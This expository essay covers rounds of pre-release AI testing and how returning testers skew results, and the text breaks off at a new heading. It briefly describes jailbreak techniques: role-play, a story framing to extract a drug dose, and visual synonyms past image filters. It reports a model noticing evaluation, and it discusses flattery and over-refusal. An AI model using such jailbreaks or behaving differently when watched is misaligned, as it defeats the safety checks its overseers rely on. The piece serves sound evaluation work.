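# Testing AI behaviour in rounds before release, and what happens when the same people test every round

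## What testing in rounds involves

Before a company releases an AI model, people talk to it and write down what it does badly. The company changes the model, and people talk to it again. A *round* is one period of testing, on a version that stays fixed until the testers have reported back to the company. A *build* is the version being tested, which includes the model and any instructions and safeguards the company has added. A *returning tester* has tested an earlier build of the same model, while a *fresh tester* has not, even if they have spent years testing other AI systems.

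The software and instructions around a model matter more than one might expect. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, could hold a spoken conversation, and in testing it occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes two fixes. The company trained the model on a set of approved voices, and it added a separate program that ends the conversation when the output voice strays from the approved one. For a limited early trial of the voice feature, it also told the model not to sing, to guard against copyright trouble. The voice-checking program and the instruction not to sing didn't change the model itself, but a returning tester would have been testing a different product.

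### What changes between builds

The larger changes come from *post-training*. A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text, which makes it good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training then shapes the model's manner, including how warm it is, how readily it admits ignorance, and what it refuses.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) has an unusually plain account of the procedure. The company starts by training the model on ideal responses, which people or existing models have written. Then comes reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and produces responses, the company rates them by several "reward signals", and an update makes the higher-rated kind of response more likely next time. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules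 for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. If r₁, r₂ and so on are an answer's scores on the separate signals, training pushes up something like

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the developer chooses the weights w. The real arrangement is surely messier than a sum, but the sum is enough to show why repairs don't stay local. Adding a signal, or raising one weight to cure one fault, weakens the relative pull of all the others.

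OpenAI builds an update out of many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's early explanation was that changes which had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. A tester in the second round therefore has a somewhat different model, not just the old one with its bugs fixed, and the new faults may be in very different areas from the old ones.

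### Why people have to do some of the testing

Developers also have many automatic tests. Typically a program gives the model a fixed set of prompts, and another program, often a language model, scores the answers. These tests are cheap to run, and every build gets the same questions. Few methods work better for testing mathematics or responses to a known list of harmful requests.

Automatic testing is weaker for behaviour, mainly because somebody has to think of a fault before anybody can write a test for it. Refusals, for example, can go wrong in both directions. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to refuse to identify a stranger from a recording of their voice, but still to identify a famous quotation read aloud. In OpenAI's tests, correct refusals rose from 0.83 in an early build to 0.98 in the deployed one, and correct compliance rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the deployed build still mishandled about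 one in six of the permitted requests. An automatic test can measure that rate once someone has anticipated the problem, but people have to judge whether it is tolerable and how irritating the refusals are.

Flattery is even harder to test for, because a flattering answer can look good on its own, the problem may show only over a long conversation, and the user may enjoy it. OpenAI's launch checks for its April 2025 update did not include a test for flattery.

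Automatic tests have improved a good deal since then. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had simulated users hold extended conversations with the model about mental health and emotional reliance, and scored every reply. Such tests cover some of what once needed a patient human tester, but their designers still decide what the simulated users will press on. A newer difficulty is that models increasingly give signs of recognising a test. Apollo Research, an outside group, examined a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage. At the highest reasoning effort, references to being under evaluation appeared in the model's written reasoning in 50.6% of samples. Given this and the short time it had, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. Models may find it harder to tell a tester chatting freely from a customer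 than to recognise a scripted scenario, though this is a guess.

### Who the testers are

Staff are the first to test a model. At OpenAI, internal experts spend significant time with each new model before launch, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly and also rely on judgment and taste. Largely the same people test each model, since talking to every new one is their job.

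Outside experts mostly do *red teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make the model behave badly. The people OpenAI recruited for GPT-4o had backgrounds ranging from chemistry and cybersecurity to law and child safety. Such experts also often return to test later models. For Astra, OpenAI used four private red-teaming organisations it has worked with across several launches. It considers this an advantage because the testers get to know its policies and safeguards and refine their attacks. A member of such an organisation who opens the first build of Astra is still a fresh tester in the sense defined above, because the model is new to them, but they are far more experienced than a naive user.

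Developers also hire crowdworkers in large numbers through online platforms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists three jobs for them: preference selection (choosing the better of several answers), safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Developers ordinarily use the preference selections for training, so the same pool of workers may help both train the model and test it. How many crowdworkers return for later rounds depends on the platform's records and on whether the developer asks it to screen out earlier participants. A developer that doesn't ask will probably rehire some of them without knowing.

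Opt-in users are members of the public who volunteer to try a build early. In 2025, OpenAI said it planned to add an "alpha" phase with such volunteers for some launches. People who volunteer once seem likely to volunteer again, and they are presumably keener on the product than the average customer.

The last group are users, most of whom don't think of themselves as testers. In an *A/B test*, a developer gives randomly chosen users one of two builds and compares the outcomes. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Few users return if the developer draws a new random sample for each experiment. If each sample is 1% of users, about one participant in a hundred will have been in the previous experiment. But participants still bring habits from using the released version of the product.

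Developers rarely publish how many of their testers return for later rounds, so this account of who returns is based largely on how each group comes to take part.

### Finding faults and measuring a build

Rounds also differ in purpose. In an *exploratory round*, testers look for faults so that the developer can fix them. In a *confirmatory round*, they measure a finished build for the release decision. The developer makes no fixes afterwards, because a fix would create a new build that nobody had measured.

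These purposes require different testers. For exploring, a developer wants skilled and inventive people who follow their suspicions. If forty testers all report the same fault, thirty-nine of the reports are mostly redundant. The number of faults such people find has no clear relation to how often an ordinary user will meet one, and it doesn't need to. In a confirmatory round it does, so the testers should resemble the eventual users, or at least differ from them in a known way. They should also do comparable things on each build so that the counts can be compared. Such a group is poor at exploring because most of them will ask for recipes and help with emails, and they will miss the rare, serious fault.

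Using the explorers again for the final measurement is the more tempting mistake, because they are already there and trained. Suppose a build has 100 faults and one group's habits lead it to 30 of them. The developer fixes 27. When the same people test again in the same way, they find the other 3, so their count has fallen by 90%, although the build has lost only 27% of its faults. A fresh group whose habits led it to a random 30 of the original 100 would still find about 22.

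Real testers don't repeat their earlier steps so exactly, and their experience can also make a sound build look bad. Someone with three rounds of practice may break a model that no customer would ever break. Either way, the count reflects both the state of the build and the tester's history, and the count alone can't separate the two.

### GPT-4o's outside testers, March to June 2024

OpenAI documented its red teaming of GPT-4o in rounds, with a headcount for each. More than 100 outside red teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, had access to successive builds in four phases from early March to late June 2024.

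| Phase | Testers | Build | Input and output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Audio and text in; audio and text out | Single exchange |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Audio, image and text in; audio and text out | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved safety measures | Audio, image and text in; audio, image and text out | Multiple exchanges |
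| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio and video in; audio out | Multiple exchanges in real time |

The testers used an internal tool for the first three phases, then the voice feature in the iPhone app for the fourth, as a customer would. The builds grew more complete up to the third phase. The fourth build produced only audio but was closer to release. Some of the testing took place after OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May. The red teamers mainly probed the new risk from speech.

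The first three phases were exploratory, and OpenAI says the third informed further improvements. The fourth was the closest to a confirmatory round, because the testers compared the performance of final candidates. But OpenAI's general brief to the red teamers was to discover capabilities, assess new risks and stress-test safety measures as these developed, and its account doesn't rule out further fixes after the fourth phase.

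The published figures don't show how many people tested in more than one phase. The four phases had 10 + 30 + 65 + 65 = 170 places. If N different people took part and no one held two places in the same phase, then 170 − N places went to people who had already tested an earlier build. That is 69 places if N is 101, the lowest number that fits "more than 100", and none if N is 170, which the phrase also allows. For example, phases 1 to 3 could have used 105 different people, and phase 4 could then have brought back everyone from phase 3. A final phase made up entirely of newcomers would fit the figures equally well, but it would provide very different evidence about a finished build.

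OpenAI turned the testers' findings into several of its quantitative evaluations, and in some cases used them to generate synthetic data aimed at particular problems. One group's findings therefore helped determine what the company measured, and quite possibly what it trained on.

### What developers disclose in 2026

Newer system cards tend to be vaguer about human testing. OpenAI gives the number of red-teaming organisations that worked on Astra, but not the number of people or the hours they spent. It does estimate that one part of its automated red teaming took 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI also reports that the outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, which ordinary users cannot. They found no jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result would be much more reassuring if forty people had tried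 for two months than if five had tried for a week. Apollo Research's separate examination lasted three days.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Opus 5 in-house. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons, it generally evaluates several snapshots during training and bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The trend is useful evidence when the test stays the same from one snapshot to the next. An automatic test can stay the same, but a panel of people who learn something in each round can't, at least not without help.

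Other developers also disclose few details about their testing. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), third-party evaluators red-teamed an early version of the model, which presumably differed somewhat from the one customers received. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, cites Google's statement that its own safety teams and "external raters" red-team the Gemini app, and notes that Google does not name the outsiders. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic model, the blogger thezvi complained that evaluation was becoming more automated and that outside testers now got only days, which he thought too few. He is a critic arguing a case, but Apollo's three days with Astra, at a different company, are consistent with his complaint about time.

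Shorter testing periods make quick rounds more attractive, which in turn encourages calling back the same testers, since they need no recruiting or briefing. This raises the questions of whether more and faster rounds lead to better decisions about release, and how taking part in earlier rounds affects the evidence testers produce. Hardly any studies have directly measured the effect of returning testers on AI evaluation, so much of the relevant evidence comes from survey research, online experiments, usability testing and dataset building.

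## Planning the rounds and the speed of feedback

For each round, a developer has to decide what it wants to find out, which build to give testers, and how long to wait before changing anything. These decisions constrain one another. A developer can't learn from a half-trained model whether customers will like the finished product, and five people testing for an afternoon will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a hundred conversations.

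### Choosing a question for each round

Microsoft's internal AI Red Team had tested more than 100 of the company's AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues advise starting from a harm and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it deliberately or an ordinary user could cause it by accident. It helps to consider what the model can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, won't follow harmful instructions written in it, so testing that attack would probably waste time. A model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with a short story.

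This produces a list of worries, but a round also needs a question that its results could answer. The US standards agency NIST has a good set of questions for ARIA, its AI assessment programme. In the draft *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues divide testing into three levels. Model testing uses a short script of prompts to check whether an application and its safeguards perform as claimed. In red teaming, the questions are how many forbidden results people can produce when they try, and under what conditions the safeguards fail or hold. In field testing, they are how often people meet helpful or harmful information in regular use, how they interpret it, and what they intend to do next.

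In the pilot reported in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST gave them three harmless tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. The first was to discuss a television series without revealing the plot beyond a given episode, as a substitute for guarding dangerous information. The others were to plan meals around people's allergies and preferences, and to give travel advice without inventing places. Red teamers were instructed to make the applications break the rules, while field testers chatted until they had what they needed and then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and counted an application as breaking the rules if it revealed forbidden content or withheld permitted content.

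NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where a higher score means more risk:

| Level | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, since each has a different application and task. Comparing the levels within a column is more useful, although the levels didn't use quite the same questions. Each level produced the worst score for one of the applications. A developer relying on the script alone would have thought the travel planner nearly faultless and the meal planner much worse than its users found it.

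*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests several explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have missed problems that the annotators spotted, the application may cope badly with single scripted prompts, or the script may not resemble the way people plan meals. The paper also warns that the planner's high scores came from small samples. The television application is a clearer case for asking ordinary users. The median field tester strongly disagreed that it had revealed spoilers, but gave it only middling marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. An application can avoid spoilers by saying little, and a round that only counted spoilers would have missed the middling marks.

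*Reality Check* (2025), a paper by several of the people behind ARIA, argues that field testing also makes test material less likely to leak into a model's training, because nobody can easily anticipate the prompts that thousands of people make up themselves. The pilot had 51 red teamers and only 19 field testers, so it could hardly test this argument.

In October 2024, the organisation Humane Intelligence and an unnamed US government partner held a red-teaming exercise on office software. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports that they chose the red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. These people were presumably new to the products, since the pilot had tested different ones, but they were far from typical testers. Such a group suits an exploratory round much better than a confirmatory one.

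### Choosing the build

OpenAI's staff have set out the choice of build in some detail. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access:

| Build | What a developer can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | The model's underlying abilities and risks, in time for the earliest post-training | Testers find it harder to use, and it doesn't behave like the product |
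| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, in time for more post-training and the first outer safeguards | It still isn't as safe as the product will be |
| Before release, with model and system safeguards | How the model and the software around it work together | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
| Released product | How the whole live service behaves | Users already have it |

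Early findings can influence training, but some will be out of date by release because the developer has since made the model more capable or added safeguards. How long a finding stays accurate probably depends on its subject. If a chemist discovers that an early build can plan a difficult synthesis, later builds most likely still have that knowledge, even if they have learned to refuse such requests. A finding about the exact wording that gets past a refusal may no longer hold after another week of training.

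Testers also can't attack a safeguard until it exists. Red teamers testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past its defences by asking for "visual synonyms", harmless things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. The red teamers couldn't have found this gap by testing the model before it had defences, and if they had found it later, OpenAI might not have had time to close it before release.

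The main weakness of late builds is that they leave little time for repairs. Usability testers, who watch people use software to see where they get stuck, know this problem well. *Using the RITE method to improve products* (Medlock, Wixon and colleagues, 2002) lists late feedback as one of four reasons product teams leave known problems unrepaired. The others are that the decision-makers don't believe the problem is real, that repairs compete with new features for money and staff, and that nobody is sure the proposed repair will work. All of these seem likely to get worse as a release date approaches.

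One way to decide when to run each round is to ask what the developer could still do if it found a problem. Suppose that release is ten weeks away and that retraining and rechecking the model takes three. The developer can still retrain the model in response to findings from week four. Findings from week nine can justify a delay or perhaps a new filter, but an ingrained fault in the model's manner will either delay the release or remain in the released model. Exploratory rounds therefore belong on early and middle builds, with at least one on a build that already has its outer safeguards. The confirmatory round needs to use the build that customers will get, or something very close to it.

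### Why small rounds find common faults

Suppose that a fault appears in a share p of sessions. One session misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent sessions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five sessions have an 83% chance of finding a fault that appears in 30% of sessions, but only a 5% chance of finding one that appears in 1% of sessions. Raising that 5% to 95% takes about 300 sessions. As a rough rule, if an uncommon fault appears in a fraction p of sessions, a 95% chance of finding it requires 3/p sessions.

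The formula assumes that testers recognise the fault whenever it appears. If they notice it only half the time, they will catch a fault that appears in 30% of sessions in only 15% of them, and they will have a 56% chance of finding it in five sessions. The formula also assumes that the sessions are independent, which they aren't when the same person runs several of them with the same habits.

The case for short cycles is that most of the common faults turn up within five sessions, so a sixth tester will mostly find the same ones again. That tester would be more useful on a repaired build, where they could check the repairs and look for problems the old faults had hidden.

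Medlock and colleagues described Rapid Iterative Testing and Evaluation (RITE), a method built on this idea. The team watches one participant, then meets immediately to sort the problems. If a problem has an obvious cause and a quick solution, the team fixes it before the next participant arrives, sometimes within hours. If the solution is obvious but slow, the team starts work on it and switches to the new version when it is ready. If the cause is unclear, or the test itself may have caused the problem, the team watches more people first.

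Their case study was the tutorial of the computer game Age of Empires II. The 16 participants had never played a real-time strategy game. The team changed the tutorial six times, the first time after a single participant. That participant was supposed to chop wood but had no trees on the screen. The designers added some trees and taught players how to look for more, and none of the next 15 participants had the problem. Some revisions temporarily increased errors, because people got further and met problems that nobody had reached before. By the end the team had found 31 problems and fixed 30.

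The team had to redo 6 of its 36 fixes, which is 17% (the paper prints 20%). In one case, six of eight participants tried to turn their villagers into swordsmen instead of making new ones. The game said "train units" in some places and "create units" in others, so the team changed everything to "train". The next participant made the same mistake. The team then changed the wording to "create", and the next seven participants had no trouble. Checking these fixes needed new people, since anyone who had already learned how to make swordsmen would have got it right with either wording.

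After the last revision, six more participants met none of the problems the team had fixed. By the same formula, a fault that still affected 30% of players would have shown up among six people 88% of the time, and one that affected 10% would have shown up 47% of the time. Medlock and colleagues treat these percentages as the likelihood that the fixes worked, but that likelihood also depends on how often the team's fixes fail. If one fix in six fails, and a failed fix leaves the fault affecting 10% of players, then after six sessions without the fault there is still about a one-in-ten chance that it remains.

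RITE carries over only partly to language models. A fault such as a missing tree affects everyone, while a model may flatter one user and not the next, and a repair often makes a fault rarer without removing it. If a repair cuts a fault from 30% of sessions to 10%, there is still a 59% chance that it won't appear in any of five sessions. The causes of faults are also harder to identify. A developer can rewrite the model's instructions in an afternoon, and RITE suits that kind of change quite well, but changing the model's training takes longer and can unintentionally alter other behaviour.

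This last difference also weakens one of the best arguments for many tiny rounds. Medlock and colleagues point out that most of the tutorial stayed the same between versions, so each new participant also retested the old parts. Over sixty rounds of five people, a rare fault in an unchanged part would have 300 chances to appear. If post-training has shifted the whole model between rounds, those 300 sessions were run on different versions of it, and adding them together is much harder to justify.

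### Break-and-fix cycles on language models

Microsoft followed a slower version of this pattern for Phi-3, a series of small language models that it released in 2024. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a five-stage "break-fix" cycle. The developers assembled safety data, trained the model on it, ran a wide range of evaluations, gave the most promising candidates to the AI Red Team, and used the results to decide what the next training should address. They repeated the cycle several times.

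Within this cycle the developers ran a faster one, training and evaluating many candidates before choosing which to give to the red team. This seems a good use of human attention, because people don't spend time on a build that an automatic test could have rejected. The red team worked independently of the people doing the safety training, whereas in RITE the designers sat in on the sessions and agreed the repairs on the spot. Independence protects the testing from the hopes of the people whose work is being tested, although it presumably slows the handover.

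Microsoft measured the gain by running a set of the red team's prompts on the models before and after several rounds. Harmful output fell by 75% on average. But the red team's findings had also guided the training, so the models would be expected to do especially well on the red team's prompts. The figure is good evidence that the cycle fixed the problems the testers had found, but weaker evidence about what other people would find.

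Later in 2024, the red team brought in fluent speakers of four languages to test a multilingual successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, by hand. The model resisted common jailbreaks, but role-playing over several turns drew sexual and violent content from it in every language, including English. Because this was a different model, the result doesn't measure how well the Phi-3 repairs held up, but it does show that a model can resist well-known attacks and still have a serious weakness to another kind.

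*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes two weeks of red-team testing on the next model in the family. The red team imitated both average users and attackers, and the developers then used further rounds of safety training to address the risky behaviours it had found. The red team also tried strings of characters that it had computed to break a Phi-3 model, but they didn't work on Phi-4. The new model may have been harder to break, or the strings may just have been specific to the old one.

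Meta tested Llama 2, an older model from 2023, in red-teaming exercises that it repeated over several months as it produced new versions. More than 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Meta reported that, for the model with 7 billion parameters, the number of prompts per person per hour that drew a violating answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over the exercises. On average, each new candidate refused 90% of the prompts that had worked in the previous exercise.

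Neither figure shows how the model would respond to new testers. If some of the testers had returned from earlier rounds, the hourly rate would depend on their past testing as well as on the model. The rate would fall once Meta had trained the model against their usual tricks, even if newcomers with other tricks would succeed as often as before. If practice had made the returning testers more skilled, the rate would understate the model's improvement.

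The 90% is tied even more closely to the earlier testers, because it covers only prompts they had already written. Meta used data from the exercises to train the model further, so the model should at least refuse the old prompts. Some of the repairs may have been fitted fixes, which remove the faults these testers find but leave similar faults that other people could find. Asking new people to pursue the same forbidden goals in their own words would have been more informative.

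Both figures also improve when a model refuses harmless requests. A model that refused every request would score 0 violations per hour and block 100% of the old prompts, but it would be useless. A developer who tracks these numbers also needs to track how often the model refuses harmless requests.

### What speed costs

Some harms develop too slowly to appear in a short round. If it takes three weeks of daily conversation before someone starts to rely on a model in an unhealthy way, then p is zero for a one-hour session, and 300 such sessions are no better than five. ARIA's pilot had this limitation by design. Applications had to be resettable to the same starting state, and Schwartz and colleagues left modelling users over longer periods outside the programme's scope, though they called it important for future evaluations. A developer could keep one group of people on a single build for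 a month while quick rounds continue elsewhere. The group's findings would concern an old build, but that's better than having no findings about slow harms.

Quick fixes can also break other things. This happened a couple of times with the Age of Empires tutorial, though the team believed it had caught the damage. Medlock and colleagues also warn against making many changes at once, because nobody can then tell which one did the harm. A short cycle can help if developers use it to test one small change at a time, but it causes problems if they use it to fit in more changes without checks between them.

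A well-known side effect of safety repairs is that language models refuse too much. Microsoft tested this with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that sound alarming but are safe. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts and 26.4% of the harmless ones. Phi-3-medium refused fewer of both, 79.0% and 12.4%. A version of Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the harmful prompts but only 2.4% of the harmless ones, so a model can refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones. Every round should include the same set of ordinary requests, because otherwise a developer could mistake a model that refuses more of everything for a safer one.

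After a red-teaming campaign, somebody has to read the reports, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a key challenge. For each example, the company has to work out whether an existing policy covers it and whether the model broke that policy. If no policy applies, the company must decide whether to write one or change the behaviour it wants from the model. OpenAI asks red teamers to record the conversation, the type of problem, its severity and their reasons for that rating, usually in a set format. This makes the reports easier to sort, but the company still has to judge each example.

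In ARIA's pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. Before any calibration, they couldn't determine whether the application had broken its rules in 111 of their 964 risk assessments. These conversations were about television, food and travel, and medical advice or subtle flattery would probably be harder to assess. Automation can make the imbalance worse. Microsoft's red team now uses software to generate attacks and score the answers because there are too many products to test entirely by hand, but for Phi-3 its members still checked the scored results manually.

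If the next round starts before anyone has read the last one's reports, the testers will spend it finding the same faults again. The right length for a cycle therefore depends on reading and repair as much as on testing. A round that has to catch faults appearing in 1% of sessions needs about 300 sessions, which 30 testers doing two a day would finish in five days. This is optimistic, because ten sessions from each of 30 people are worth less than one session from each of 300. At ten minutes per conversation, reading them all takes 50 hours, or a little over three days for two people. With a week for retraining and automatic checks, the cycle lasts about two and a half working weeks. A change to the model's instructions, aimed at a fault that half the testers have met, could complete the cycle in a day or two with five new testers.

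## How people change when they test again

*Tester drift* is a change in how testers act or judge, caused by their earlier testing and not by the model. Before a fault reaches the developer, a tester has to provoke it, notice it and think it worth reporting. Earlier rounds can make each of these steps more or less likely.

### How drift arises

Practice makes people better at provoking faults. Suppose a tester spends most of the first round discovering that a chatbot refuses to state a dangerous dose of a drug, but will write a short story in which a nurse states it. In the second round the tester starts with the story and has nearly the whole session left to look for other weaknesses. The tester finds more faults even if the model has not changed, which makes the later build look worse.

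The habits testers form in one round often hide faults in the next. Someone who noticed that the first build lost track of long messages may have learned to send short questions, one at a time. If the second build has the same weakness, this tester won't see it, and the build will look better to them than to new users, who still paste in long messages. The habit can also hide a repair, because a tester who never sends long messages won't notice that the developer has fixed how the build handles them.

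People also get used to quirks. If an early build opens every reply by praising the question, almost everyone will complain in the first round. By the third, some testers will have learned to skip the first line, so complaints will fall even though the praise continues, and the build will look better than it is. Testers can also tire of things they liked. A joke that pleased them in the first week may annoy them by the fourth, making an unchanged model look worse.

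A returning tester may judge a build against an earlier one instead of a fixed standard. If the first build invented a source in one answer out of five and the second does so in one out of ten, the second may seem excellent to them. A new tester just sees a chatbot that invents a source in one answer out of ten. The error depends on the order of the builds, because the same second build would have seemed terrible after one that invented a source in one answer out of fifty.

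Knowing what the developer meant to fix can also make testers stricter or more lenient. If they hear that the new build flatters less, some will look for remaining flattery and report mild praise they would once have ignored. Others will assume the problem is solved and judge the responses generously. Both groups probably pay less attention to everything else, so they may miss a new fault in the model's arithmetic. Keeping the release notes secret only partly prevents this, because testers remember what they complained about.

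Fatigue mostly makes the model look better than it is. In the ninth conversation of the day, a tester may skim a long answer and miss a wrong date in the fourth paragraph. Tired testers also end conversations sooner, so they miss faults that appear only after twenty exchanges. Occasionally, though, a bored tester marks down a good answer out of irritation.

Dropout can change the results of a round even if the remaining testers behave exactly as they did before. Suppose 25 of 40 volunteers give a build 8 out of 10 and the other 15 give it 4, for an average of 6.5. If 12 of the dissatisfied volunteers don't come back, and everyone else gives the next build the same score as before, the average rises to 7.6. Nobody has changed their mind, so this isn't strictly tester drift, but a developer can't tell the difference by comparing the two averages. The keenest red teamers may well be the best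 attackers, and if they are the ones who stay, dropout will make the next build look worse.

### The net direction

These influences act on the same number. Roughly,

chance of a report = chance of provoking the fault × chance of noticing it × chance of reporting it

Suppose a tester provokes a particular fault in 30% of sessions, notices it 80% of the time, and reports it 90% of the times they notice it. The chance of a report is then 21.6% per session. After two rounds with an unchanged model, practice has raised the provocation rate to 40% and familiarity has lowered the noticing rate to 60%. The chance of a report is still 21.6%, even though the tester has changed. If fatigue also lowers the reporting rate to 75%, the chance falls to 18%, and the fault seems a sixth less common. If practice has instead raised the provocation rate to 50%, with no fatigue, the chance is 27%, and the fault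 seems a quarter more common.

A developer therefore can't assume that returning testers are too harsh or too lenient, or correct their counts by a standard amount. The balance probably differs between a red teamer, who gains a lot from practice, and a volunteer who chats about recipes. (The developer may also have trained the model on these people's complaints, but that is a change in the model and a separate problem.)

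### Learning what works on a model

Some of the clearest evidence that testers improve with practice comes from a small South Korean study. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 students and graduates of regional universities, a group that many Koreans look down on, to get commercial chatbots to produce stereotypes about such graduates. Each participant had 45 minutes. Together they made 82 attempts and counted 52 as successes. Most failed at first, but after participants got their first harmful answer, their attacks became more sophisticated and succeeded more often.

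Testers formed habits just as quickly. Five of one participant's eight attacks asked the chatbot to play a role, keeping the same framework but changing the character and setting. Role-play was the group's most popular approach and worked in 26 of 37 attempts, while inventing a provocative scenario worked in 9 of 11. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, but a tester whose usual approach works seven times out of ten has little reason to look for another. All of this happened within one session, so even a new tester is inexperienced only for the first part of a round.

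A much larger experiment separates an improvement in a model from a change in how people use it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied 1,893 people who tried to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each person had at least ten attempts and was randomly assigned either DALL-E 2 or the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which. A program scored how closely each result resembled the target.

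The DALL-E 3 users did better by 0.0164 on this measure, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer on average, and they were more likely to build on their previous prompt. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, the researchers ran prompts from each group through both models. This allowed them to split the gain:

total gain = (old prompts on new model − old prompts on old model) + (new prompts on new model − old prompts on new model)

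The first bracket, the gain from the model alone, was 0.0084. The second, the gain from people adapting to the model, was 0.0079. About half of the improvement therefore came from people writing their prompts differently. The newer prompts gave no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which presumably couldn't use the extra detail.

If something similar holds for chatbots, a returning tester who reuses their old prompts may see only about half of an improvement. The new build would then seem worse to them than to someone who has adapted to it. But this is partly realistic, because existing customers will also bring their old prompts to the new model.

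In a third group, GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without telling them before DALL-E 3 received them. This removed 58% of the newer model's advantage, partly because the rewriting added unwanted details. A similar hidden change between builds could make a returning tester's practised prompts less effective, and the tester might well blame the model.

The experiment by Jahani and colleagues applies only partly to rounds of chatbot testing. It involved images and a single session, and no participant switched models, so it doesn't show how people who have spent a month with an old build would adapt to a new one. They may adapt more slowly than these newcomers did, or faster because they know what to try.

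### Standards that move

The closest evidence on changing standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors judged unchanged models more and more harshly from 2023 to 2024. Their opinion of the answers' quality fell, but their preferences between answers didn't shift. Individual raters became harsher, and the pattern also appeared across groups that joined at different times, so turnover among visitors can't fully explain it.

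A developer that asks the same people to score each build out of ten could therefore see the scores fall even if the model stays the same. But AI was improving quickly during this period, and the visitors had probably used better models elsewhere, which may explain part of their harshness. If so, new testers recruited in June might also be harder to please than those recruited in January, even though neither group had rated answers on the site before. Comparing each model with unchanged models judged in the same period removed the drift, because it affected all the models alike.

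Standards can also shift over a much shorter time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled passages from research papers, partly by whether the wording annoyed them. One called 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which suggests that the change happened between sessions, not through gradual tiring. However, the evidence is thin. Of the 80 passages that secretly appeared twice, this person changed two to "annoying" and none the other way, which could easily be chance. The other annotator's rate hardly moved after the first fifth of the work.

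As testers get used to a chatbot's manner, their ratings of its likeability may change more than their ratings of its usefulness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people used AI over the course of a month, and some of the AI behaved as though it wanted a relationship with them. People found this behaviour appealing at first, especially in moderate amounts, but less so with continued exposure. Their judgments of how useful the AI was stayed steady. If the same people test a warm chatbot every round, its likeability scores could therefore fall each time, even if new testers would like it as much as before. Questions about whether it solved the tester's problem may be safer to repeat.

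There is less evidence on what happens when people know which faults the developer meant to fix, but some studies suggest a similar problem in automatic testing. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight language models used as judges gave lower scores when their prompt presented a text as a revision and included information such as an earlier score. Feffer, Qian and colleagues found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) that the wording of the instructions affected how often simulated attackers succeeded. These results don't show how people would react, but they suggest that replacing returning testers with software won't necessarily remove the influence of what the tester has been told.

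### Effects that last from one experiment to the next

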